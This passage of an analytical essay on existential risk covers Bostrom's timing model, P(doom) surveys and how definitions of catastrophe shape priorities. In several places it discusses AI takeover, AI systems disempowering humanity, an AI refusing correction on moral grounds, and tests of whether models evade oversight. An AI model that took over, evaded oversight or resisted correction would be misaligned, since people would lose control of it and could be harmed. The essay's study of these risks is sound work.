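Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines (0.105, the continuous equivalent of a tenth a year). The formula gives a risk of 19%, which research reaches after about nine years. Another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal. Waiting nine years instead of launching today raises the average person's expected remaining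 life from 700 years to about 910.

This model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the population each year, but the model assumes 2.5% from the start. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait in the example would be about 20 years. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so a more realistic answer is between nine and 20 years.

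Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future would wait longer still, because ordinary deaths don't reduce humanity's potential. For that person, the main cost of delay is that something else might destroy humanity's future first. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% a year. The same example then gives these results:

| | People alive today | Long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost of a year's delay | 2.5% of people die | 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe |
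| Best time to launch | After about 9 years | After about 38 years |
| Risk at launch | 19% | 1% |

At the model's death rate, about three-fifths of the people now alive would die during a 38-year wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighed AI risk against other dangers. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles.

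Bostrom's more elaborate models usually recommend delays of less than ten years, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast and pointless if it progresses very slowly. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test, so he favours reaching AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. People who are old, ill or poor have the most reason to want an early launch. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

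### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The 97% threshold depends on adding up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom says in a note that the risk could also mean the expected share of people who die. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would reject that trade as mass murder.

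The calculation also counts only extinction as failure. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100% on his assumptions. Future 3 would count as a success if the humans living comfortably in it also received the new medicine.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. For instance, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Another reader argued that the ethical framework predetermined the answer, because almost any gamble is worth taking if only existing people's welfare matters and only AI can make them live for centuries.

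Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of studying the stance, but a weaker defence of the paper's comparison with surgery. The paper presents this comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence in general, even though a failed operation kills only the patient and superintelligence could kill everyone.

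Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%. Readers also complained that Bostrom had not estimated the chance of developing life-extending medicine without superintelligence. He agreed that progress on such medicine would justify waiting longer.

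In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain than most people from an early AI launch, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### What governments should spend on living citizens

Concern for living people also supports spending to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. This definition excludes future 7, though they note that the same measures would help against smaller disasters.

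US agencies value safety by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to save one expected life. Shulman and Thornley take this figure from the low end of the Department of Transportation's range. They then consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years:

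1. They assume that the package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of all people, so among 330 million Americans the package saves about 180,000 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

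The package therefore passes the test on cautious assumptions about prices and discounting. The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which rests on the judgement that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. The package would fail on the benefits to living Americans alone if the reduction were below about 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

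Their estimate of the danger also mixes two definitions. They use Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI over the next century as the probability that AI kills at least five billion people, but Ord's definition includes futures 3 and 4, in which most people could survive. Mixing the definitions makes the danger to life look better established than it is, though it doesn't directly change the $646 billion, which depends only on the assumed reduction.

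Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and no democracy could keep that up. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy, because it would pay for the most effective measures.

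A policy based only on benefits to people alive today would not fund everything a longtermist wants. Refuges in which a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They find some hope that citizens would be willing in a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

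The calculation also leaves out a peaceful loss of human influence, because it puts a price only on deaths. A government could include that loss by asking what citizens would pay to keep control of their future, but people may find this question much harder to answer than one about car safety.

Spending on safety research can also reduce the conflict over delay. If research in the earlier example cut the risk by a fifth each year instead of a tenth, the best wait for people alive today would fall from about nine years to seven, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%.

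## What estimates of "doom" refer to

Shulman and Thornley used an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe as an estimate of the probability of mass death. People make the same substitution, less visibly, whenever they compare two figures for P(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Someone with fixed beliefs about the future can truthfully give her P(doom) as 6% or 58%, depending on which outcomes she counts as doom.

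### One forecaster, five answers

Suppose a forecaster gives futures 1 to 7 probabilities of 6%, 2%, 12%, 8%, 30%, 2% and 5%, and the remaining 35% to a good future. Her "risk from AI" then depends on what the interviewer asks.

| Question | Futures that count | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will humans die out and leave no conscious successors? | 1 | 6% |
| Will *Homo sapiens* come to an end? | 1, 2 | 8% |
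| Will there be a harmful AI takeover? | 1, 3, 6 | 20% |
| Will there be a harmful AI takeover or permanent rule by a few people? | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 28% |
| Will humanity lose most of its potential? | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 58% |

More than half of the 58% comes from future 5, in which everyone is free and prosperous. A newspaper that illustrated the figure with a ruined city would therefore mislead its readers, even if it reported the number correctly.

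Her answers differ so much because she puts a lot of probability on outcomes between extinction and a good future. Someone who expected every AI takeover to kill everyone, and every free society to flourish, would give nearly the same answer to all five questions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his P(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. A LessWrong commenter who discussed these figures gave his own as 60% and 10%. Their estimates for extinction by 2050 are close, but the commenter's P(doom) is five times Buterin's.

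### What AI Impacts asked

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its 2023 survey, in which each researcher who got a question about extinction saw one of three versions. All three versions were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they described the cause or the period differently.

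| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second version describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected their answers. Perhaps "inability to control" brought a particular story to mind. The 100-year limit had less effect, lowering the mean by about two percentage points and leaving the median unchanged.

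None of the versions separates extinction from disempowerment, so a headline saying that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction overstates what they said. The invented forecaster would answer 20% if she counted futures 1, 3 and 6. She would answer 30% if she also counted the voluntary ending in future 2 and treated rule by a few humans as disempowerment of "the human species".

Another question in the same survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would eventually exist, which it defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This mean is well below the 16.2% in the table, even though assuming that such machines exist should make an AI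 disaster more likely. People may give less to the worst outcome when they have to fit four others into the same 100%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told people to assume high-level machine intelligence. The question about long-run impact does include that assumption, but the three versions in the table do not. His first complaint is harder to dismiss. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Researchers can give extinction a 10% chance when asked about it, yet never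 raise it unprompted, without contradicting themselves.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio reports that the mean answer to the first version of the question was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. This comparison is fairer than most because the wording stayed the same. Across all three versions combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

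About a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited took part. Everyone invited had published in leading academic venues in 2023, so the survey probably under-represents staff at the top AI companies, who now publish there less often. By September 2026, the answers were more than 18 months old.

Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile of estimates in the December 2024 survey was 1% and the 75th was 25%. Each researcher had to decide what counts as "similarly severe" disempowerment, which can explain some of this gap but probably not all of it.

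Wording affects forecast dates even more. The researchers in this survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

### Similar words put to other people

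An audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question, with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% before the event, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey. The paper attributes the gap to the new word, the kind of people who attend such an event, the multiple-choice answers and two years of progress in AI. The result does not show how much "unimpeded" contributed.

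In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among 59 leaders and researchers was 25%, more than twice the AI Impacts median, even though the deadline should have lowered their answers. People who think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of reducing it, so the difference probably has more to do with who was asked than with how the question was worded.

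The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about "humanity's downfall". The newspaper defined this as extinction caused by advanced AI before 2050, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the evidence very weak or declined to estimate. Under the newspaper's definition, the professors' figures could include future 3, which is not clear from the word "downfall" alone.

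### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. Humanity would therefore count as extinct with 4,000 survivors, even if their descendants later repopulated the world.

Grace and colleagues report that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, while AI experts gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe, where the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity rather than nearly everyone, the medians were about 2% and 12%, four to six times as high. The experts' medians were several times the superforecasters' at both thresholds, so different definitions don't explain this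 part of the disagreement.

The invented forecaster would give a catastrophe of this kind a 13% probability, counting futures 1, 6 and 7 if the deaths came quickly enough. Future 3 would count only if the takeover itself killed a tenth of humanity. The institute still uses the 10% threshold and put such a question to its panel in late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report.

The institute later brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were about 30% and 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could do great harm in the long run, but that the harm would take much longer or fall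 short of an existential catastrophe. Because the second question changed both the outcomes and the period, the answers do not show which change affected the estimates more.

### Christiano's separate probabilities

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published a list of answers to different versions of the question about doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces it. The three main figures were:

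- **AI takeover: 22%.** This consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7% for takeover by still smarter systems that those machines build later.
- **Most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** Takeover accounts for 11% and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for 9%. "Powerful" means capable enough to make human labour obsolete.
- **Humanity irreversibly ruining its future within the same ten years: 46%.** This adds the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

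A journalist could accurately attribute 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% to him. Futurism's *AI Caramba* reports that in an interview at about the same time, he gave "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of a takeover with many or most humans dead. That fits the 11% in the list, but someone who compared it with the 46% might think he had become far more pessimistic.

The list shows that he expected most people to survive in roughly half of all takeovers. It has no separate entry for extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

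Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing on different days. At that precision, 20% and 22% are indistinguishable, but the gap between 11% and 46% reflects a real difference between outcomes.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This sounds more urgent than the list, but it gives no number and covers a different period, so it can't replace any of the earlier figures.

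### Do people count disempowerment as doom?

A poll on the EA Forum asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The choices ranged from a suffering catastrophe, through extinction and various kinds of AI rule, to a world in which everyone becomes much richer but inequality grows. Of the 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom.

The respondents were a tiny group of volunteers from a forum about effective charity, and a few probably came from LessWrong, where the organiser also advertised the poll. Some may have disagreed with the order of the scenarios, which would make a single cut-off hard to choose. The poll is weak evidence of how common the view is, even among people who discuss P(doom) regularly, but it does show that the respondents did not agree on what "doom" means.

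The poll also asked how likely AGI was to cause mass loss of life, and how likely it was to disempower humanity without mass loss of life. The median answer among about a dozen people was 15% for each. One participant gave 15% to the first and 60% to the second, so his P(doom) would be 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts as doom.

### By when?

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its opening summary changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which ends in 2030 instead of 2036. In another set of interviews that month, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's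 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives no period for his estimate, so it is unclear how far he and Hubinger disagree.

A steady risk of 0.5% a year adds up to about 5% over ten years and 39% over a century. Two people who accept that annual risk could therefore seem to disagree if one gives the ten-year figure and the other gives the figure for the century. Estimates can also start from different dates. Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI exists, so if that happened in 2045, a disaster nine years later would count toward his estimate but not toward a forecast that ends in 2050.

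### If what?

Some estimates assume that somebody builds AGI, while others include the chance that nobody does. If the invented forecaster's 20% for a harmful takeover assumes AGI, and she thinks AGI has a 70% chance of being built this century, her unconditional figure for the century is at most 14%. A sceptic who thinks AGI is far off but would be very dangerous can have a low P(doom) by 2030 and a high one by 2100.

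Estimates can also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian states in 2040. The median expert expected roughly the present number. But if AI progressed rapidly, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian. Quoting only the first answer would leave out a concern about something like future 4.

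### From which causes?

"AI risk" sometimes covers only harm from misaligned systems and sometimes any harm that AI makes possible. The first meaning would exclude Christiano's 9% for deaths without a takeover. It would also exclude future 4, where the machines obey their owners, and future 7, where a person uses AI to create a pathogen. General estimates of existential risk may also include disasters unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid impact.

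### With or without preventive effort?

Christiano's estimates take into account people's efforts to avoid disaster. When a reader asked what he would expect without those efforts, he raised the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build from 15% to about 50%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, because a company that fixes its product to sell it may also make it safer.

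The word "unimpeded" in the Harvard question may have led respondents to imagine a world without precautions, while the AI Impacts version let them decide whether to assume any. One reader of Hanania pointed out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to restrict AI. It would be a mistake to use their optimism as a reason not to restrict it, because their low estimates may depend on those restrictions.

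Estimates with the same number can differ in all these ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says that they gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduced further safeguards. They defined this harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hubinger's figure is also about 10%, but his outcome involves some 8,000 times as many deaths, and he states no condition about safeguards. Anyone who accepted his estimate would probably put the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, or only costs $100 billion, well above 10%.

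### Proposals to drop or split P(doom)

Some critics would abandon the term. One argues on the EA Forum that it seems strange to people who have never studied probability, and that opponents can dismiss any figure as invented. The critic adds that members of the AI safety community use a high number to show that they belong, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. The critic recommends ordinary language for the public, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", and an exact description of the outcome for everyone else.

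Another objection is that a bare number encourages fatalism. It can sound like a fixed property of the world, when the chance of disaster depends on what people do. Some people read P(doom) as the probability that disaster is already unavoidable.

Others want to keep the probabilities but split them. One proposal on LessWrong is to give separate figures for extinction and for permanent disempowerment. Otherwise, someone whose P(doom) of 20% covers only extinction might also think that humanity has a 90% chance of losing nearly all of its potential. The same post discusses Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put his "x-risk" at 0–10% in an interview. This estimate is fairly ordinary if he meant extinction, but unusually confident about humanity's whole future if he meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly calls for anyone assessing the danger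 to state the final outcome, its time limits and the assumptions behind it.

Splitting "doom" into categories works well in a careful essay but less well in conversation. The EA Forum poll was presented as quick, but one reader counted 25 question marks in it and said that a proper response would take many hours. More categories would also not make the numbers more accurate. Sports forecasters can lose money when they are wrong, but someone who bets on human extinction could not collect the winnings if it happened.

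### The case for keeping it

A vague number is still more precise than the phrase people usually use instead. "A serious risk" could mean 1% or 50%, so people can agree that the risk is serious without noticing that they disagree about its size. Arguing over a percentage is also an improvement on treating the answer as yes or no. One forum reader recalled Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, saying that most arguments of this kind do the latter.

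Another reader defended the number for its effect on the debate. Many people, this reader argued, had rejected longtermism as a kind of mathematical blackmail, in which even a minuscule chance of disaster could justify unlimited spending, but became more willing to listen when researchers said the chance was not minuscule. The critic who wanted to drop the term replied that one can say "bad things are likely" without a percentage. But that phrase leaves out information the number gives, since a 10% chance of extinction would be alarming even though 10% is not "likely" in ordinary speech.

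This defence supports stating probabilities more than it supports using the word "doom". The invented forecaster could say in one sentence that there is an 8% chance that *Homo sapiens* comes to an end, and a further 14% chance that AI systems rule over the remaining humans. A listener who doesn't consider future 2 or future 3 a catastrophe could then see which part of her estimate to question.

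## How the definition changes priorities

Suppose a foundation accepts the invented forecaster's probabilities and has to decide what to fund. If it wants to keep *Homo sapiens* alive, it will look first at future 1, which has a 6% chance. If it wants to protect humanity's potential, the largest danger is future 5, at 30%. Preventing pandemics or an AI takeover would not stop people from settling for too little.

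### Seven measures

The table shows which definitions most and least support each measure. Its entries are inferences from what each definition counts as a loss, not records of what anyone funds.

| Measure | Most support | Least support |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Extinction, disempowerment, lost potential | Recoverable catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI |
| Defence against pandemics | Recoverable catastrophe, harm to people alive today | Permanent disempowerment |
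| Limits on concentrated power | Curtailed potential | Extinction |
| Protection of digital minds | S-risk, and lost potential if digital minds matter | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* |
| Institutions that keep choices open | Lost potential | Extinction, recoverable catastrophe |
| Slowing AI development | Extinction, disempowerment | Harm to people alive today, if AI could cure them |
| Refuges and recovery planning | Extinction, lost potential | Harm to people alive today |

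Alignment research has wide support, but people who fear different outcomes want different kinds. Research that makes AI obey its operators helps to prevent futures 1 and 3, but it also produces the obedient AI that future 4 requires. Someone who fears future 4 would want AI that refuses to help with a coup. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) wants advanced AI to have "good, reflective values" and also to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. These two aims can conflict, because a system that refuses orders on moral grounds might also refuse correction.

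Another kind of research would try to make failure less bad. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell suggest trying to ensure that a misaligned AI produces a somewhat better future than it otherwise would, even if it kills everyone. If everyone died, this work could still be very valuable to someone who measures catastrophe by lost future value, but it would have no value to someone who cares only about people alive today.

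Pandemic defence is the clearest priority for anyone who wants to prevent future 7. Governments, companies and foundations can act on their own, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or developing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. Longtermists have a weaker reason to prevent pandemics from which humanity would recover. MacAskill and Trammell even discount a pandemic that kills every human but spares other species, because they think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation.

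An EA Forum poll, *Bioweapons are an existential risk*, shows how easily people confuse these standards. Its creator wondered whether bioweapons could kill everyone or leave too few people for humanity ever to achieve much. One reader suggested that the question might instead be whether the risk was at least as large as the risk from asteroids. Two people who agreed about how dangerous bioweapons are could therefore vote differently.

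Limiting concentrated power and protecting digital minds both matter more to people whose definition of catastrophe includes more than extinction, but the two goals can conflict. For example, giving digital minds the vote could protect them but end human control. Someone who defines catastrophe as human disempowerment would consider that a catastrophe, while someone who would welcome good successors to humanity might consider it a success. Protecting digital minds from cruelty without giving them political rights would avoid most of this conflict.

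How much separate work digital minds need depends on whether ordinary AI safety work would protect them anyway. *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* proposed a debate on this question for animals and other sentient beings. Alignment work would already cover much of the danger if AI that serves humans well would also treat other minds well, which the history of factory farming gives us reason to doubt.

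MacAskill uses **viatopia** for a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is. He suggests that in this state existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures were still open. Institutions that help society reach viatopia matter a great deal to anyone who fears future 5, whereas someone concerned only with extinction would value them mainly if they made wars and accidents less likely.

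People who agree on slowing AI can still disagree about when to do it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant wanted an immediate pause, partly to give researchers time to work on how AI systems should reason about morality. Someone replied that they would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because more capable AI could then help with such questions. They guessed that the later pause might be ten times as useful for this work. The argument is much weaker if the main fear is a takeover during those two years.

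Refuges appeal mainly to people concerned with humanity's long-run survival, and less to those who fear that the survivors would rebuild a worse society.

The definitions overlap most on preventing an AI takeover that kills people and leaves machines pursuing worthless or cruel goals. Whichever definition they use, almost everyone also has reason to test whether a model will evade oversight, since evasion could lead to a recoverable disaster as well as a permanent one. People whose main fear is future 5 have less to gain from these tests, but they still need humanity to reach the point where it can choose.

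### Surviving and flourishing

To compare work on avoiding disaster with work on improving the future, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a simple model:

value of the future = S × F

S, for "surviving", is the probability that no event by 2100 practically guarantees a nearly worthless future. F, for "flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the best feasible future. "Nearly worthless" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero on that scale. Humanity can therefore fail to survive in the model without going extinct, for example if an AI with worthless goals permanently disempowers people but doesn't kill them.

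The model multiplies three quantities: the chance that humanity gets through this century, the chance that it survives later centuries, and the value of the future if it does both. MacAskill and Trammell assume that present actions cannot change the second quantity, so it scales every option equally and does not affect the comparison.

Their example has S at 0.8 and F at 0.1.

| | S | F | Value of the future |
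|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Perfect survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| F raised by a quarter | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| F doubled | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

Removing every threat to survival adds only 0.02, the same as raising F from 10% to 12.5%. Removing the whole shortfall in flourishing adds 0.72, or 36 times as much. In general, the second gain divided by the first is

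S × (1 − F) ÷ [F × (1 − S)]

This exceeds 1 whenever S is higher than F, so the lower factor is the bigger problem. If someone thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving and keeps F at 10%, the survival problem is about twice as large as the flourishing problem.

The result also depends on the model's cut-off between survival and failure. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a human future worth 0.1 and a 20% chance of an AI takeover. If the takeover leaves nothing of value, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. If it leaves a future worth 0.02, which is above the 0.001 cut-off, S becomes 1 and F becomes 0.084. All work against takeover then counts as improving flourishing, although overall value rises only from 0.08 to 0.084. MacAskill's April 2026 repost of *The Basic Case for Better Futures* includes a note conceding that this division can be unintuitive.

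The model also assumes that F is positive. S-risks lower F, and if they lowered it to −0.1, guaranteed survival would worsen the total from −0.08 to −0.10. A person who expects suffering to outweigh everything good should then try to improve the future before trying to make survival more likely.

MacAskill and Trammell add that the worlds people save from disaster may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so its expected F is 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends entirely on the invented link between bad government and danger. The effect would disappear if the danger came from a technical accident that was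 equally likely in both worlds.

### Can anyone raise F?

Working on a large gap is useful only if people can narrow it. MacAskill calls doubt about whether they can the strongest argument against his view, and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing deserves higher priority than survival. He and Trammell write that "if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here."

It gives several reasons for pessimism. Most people already want to avoid dying, so evidence of danger may be enough to make them act, but few care how distant galaxies are used. Rules for space or digital minds usually require governments to agree, whereas one company can pay for alignment research. Many of these questions will arise only after AI becomes much more capable, and AI systems may then do the research better. A new field might also take years to produce anything useful, and superintelligence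 could already exist by then.

MacAskill replies that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked just as hopeless a decade ago. Researchers made progress by founding organisations and studying small versions of the problems. Today people could start with the values that developers give current models, or with rights over asteroid mining, which might set a precedent for the rest of space. This is a good reason to explore the subject, but it doesn't show that a rule about asteroids would still matter once someone could reach another star.

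An improvement to F also has to last. If a reform would double F but has only a one-in-five chance of lasting, it raises F to 0.12 on average and the total to 0.096, which is less than perfect survival would give. One participant in an EA Forum debate argued that extinction is one of the few outcomes whose effects clearly last (Tremlett 2025, *Discussion Thread*). But preventing extinction this century has a lasting benefit only if humanity also survives later dangers, which the model assumes.

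Much of the work that raises S also raises F. Suppose alignment research raises S from 0.80 to 0.81. If F stays at 0.10, this adds 0.001 to the value of the future. If the research also makes the surviving AI systems wiser advisers and raises F to 0.105, the total gain is about 0.005, or five times as large. Counting only the effect on S would badly undervalue the research.

The estimates are the weakest part of the case. MacAskill and Trammell consider S values from 0.65 to 0.99 and F values from 0.5 down to 0.01. Across that range, the flourishing problem is between 1.9 and 9,801 times as large as the survival problem, and they favour a figure of around 100. They also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times harder to improve. Together, these figures make flourishing work between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable at the margin as survival work, yet they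 conclude only that it is at least comparable in value. Their caution is sensible, but it shows that even they don't rely fully on the numbers. Nobody can check F against experience, because the result would take millions of years to arrive.

The model also leaves out duties to people alive today. MacAskill acknowledges that these duties generally favour survival work, so someone could accept every number in the example and still give most of her money to preventing disasters. He recommends existential risk work for many individuals, because that field is better developed and may suit their skills.

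### The EA Forum's debate

During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum asked users whether an additional person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Users marked their position on a scale from disagreement to agreement and could explain it in a comment.

A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, much as Bostrom defines humanity, so "we" could survive the death of every human. MacAskill warned during the debate that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. He expected that few people who properly understood the question would agree that preventing extinction came first.

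The footnote changed how people voted. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but he disagreed with the statement because he expected intelligent life to continue after most AI catastrophes. William Kiely ignored the footnote because it gave the question a meaning quite different from its ordinary one, and he agreed fairly strongly. Two people who both wanted more work on AI takeover could therefore vote at opposite ends of the scale.

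Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, considered changing the footnote so that a world of unconscious machines would count as extinction and one with morally valuable digital minds would not. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about value might then never agree on what counted as extinction.

The organiser's summary, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as a picture. Commenters argued for both sides, often disagreeing about tractability. Several thought that improving the future might matter more but would be much harder. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave more weight to neglect, arguing that almost everyone has a reason to worry about extinction while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future.

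Forum user jackva doubted that the debate was useful, because few measures predictably affect only one side of the question, and feared that publicly weighing extinction against missed benefits would alienate possible allies. The debate is good evidence that a definition can change how people classify the same work, but much weaker evidence that anyone changed jobs or moved money as a result.

### Effects on testing, funding and research

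California's definition of catastrophic risk affects what large developers must examine, because their published plans have to address it. It is harder to show that the law led a company to begin a particular test, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies on catastrophic risk two years earlier. The definition may have done more to make existing practices compulsory than to create new ones.

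OpenAI's decision to drop its pre-release persuasion tests is clearer evidence that priorities and categories change together. The decision came with the company's 2025 criteria for tracked dangers, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the criteria caused it. It also seems reasonable to infer that companies will rarely measure gradual losses of human influence while laws define catastrophe by casualties and property damage.

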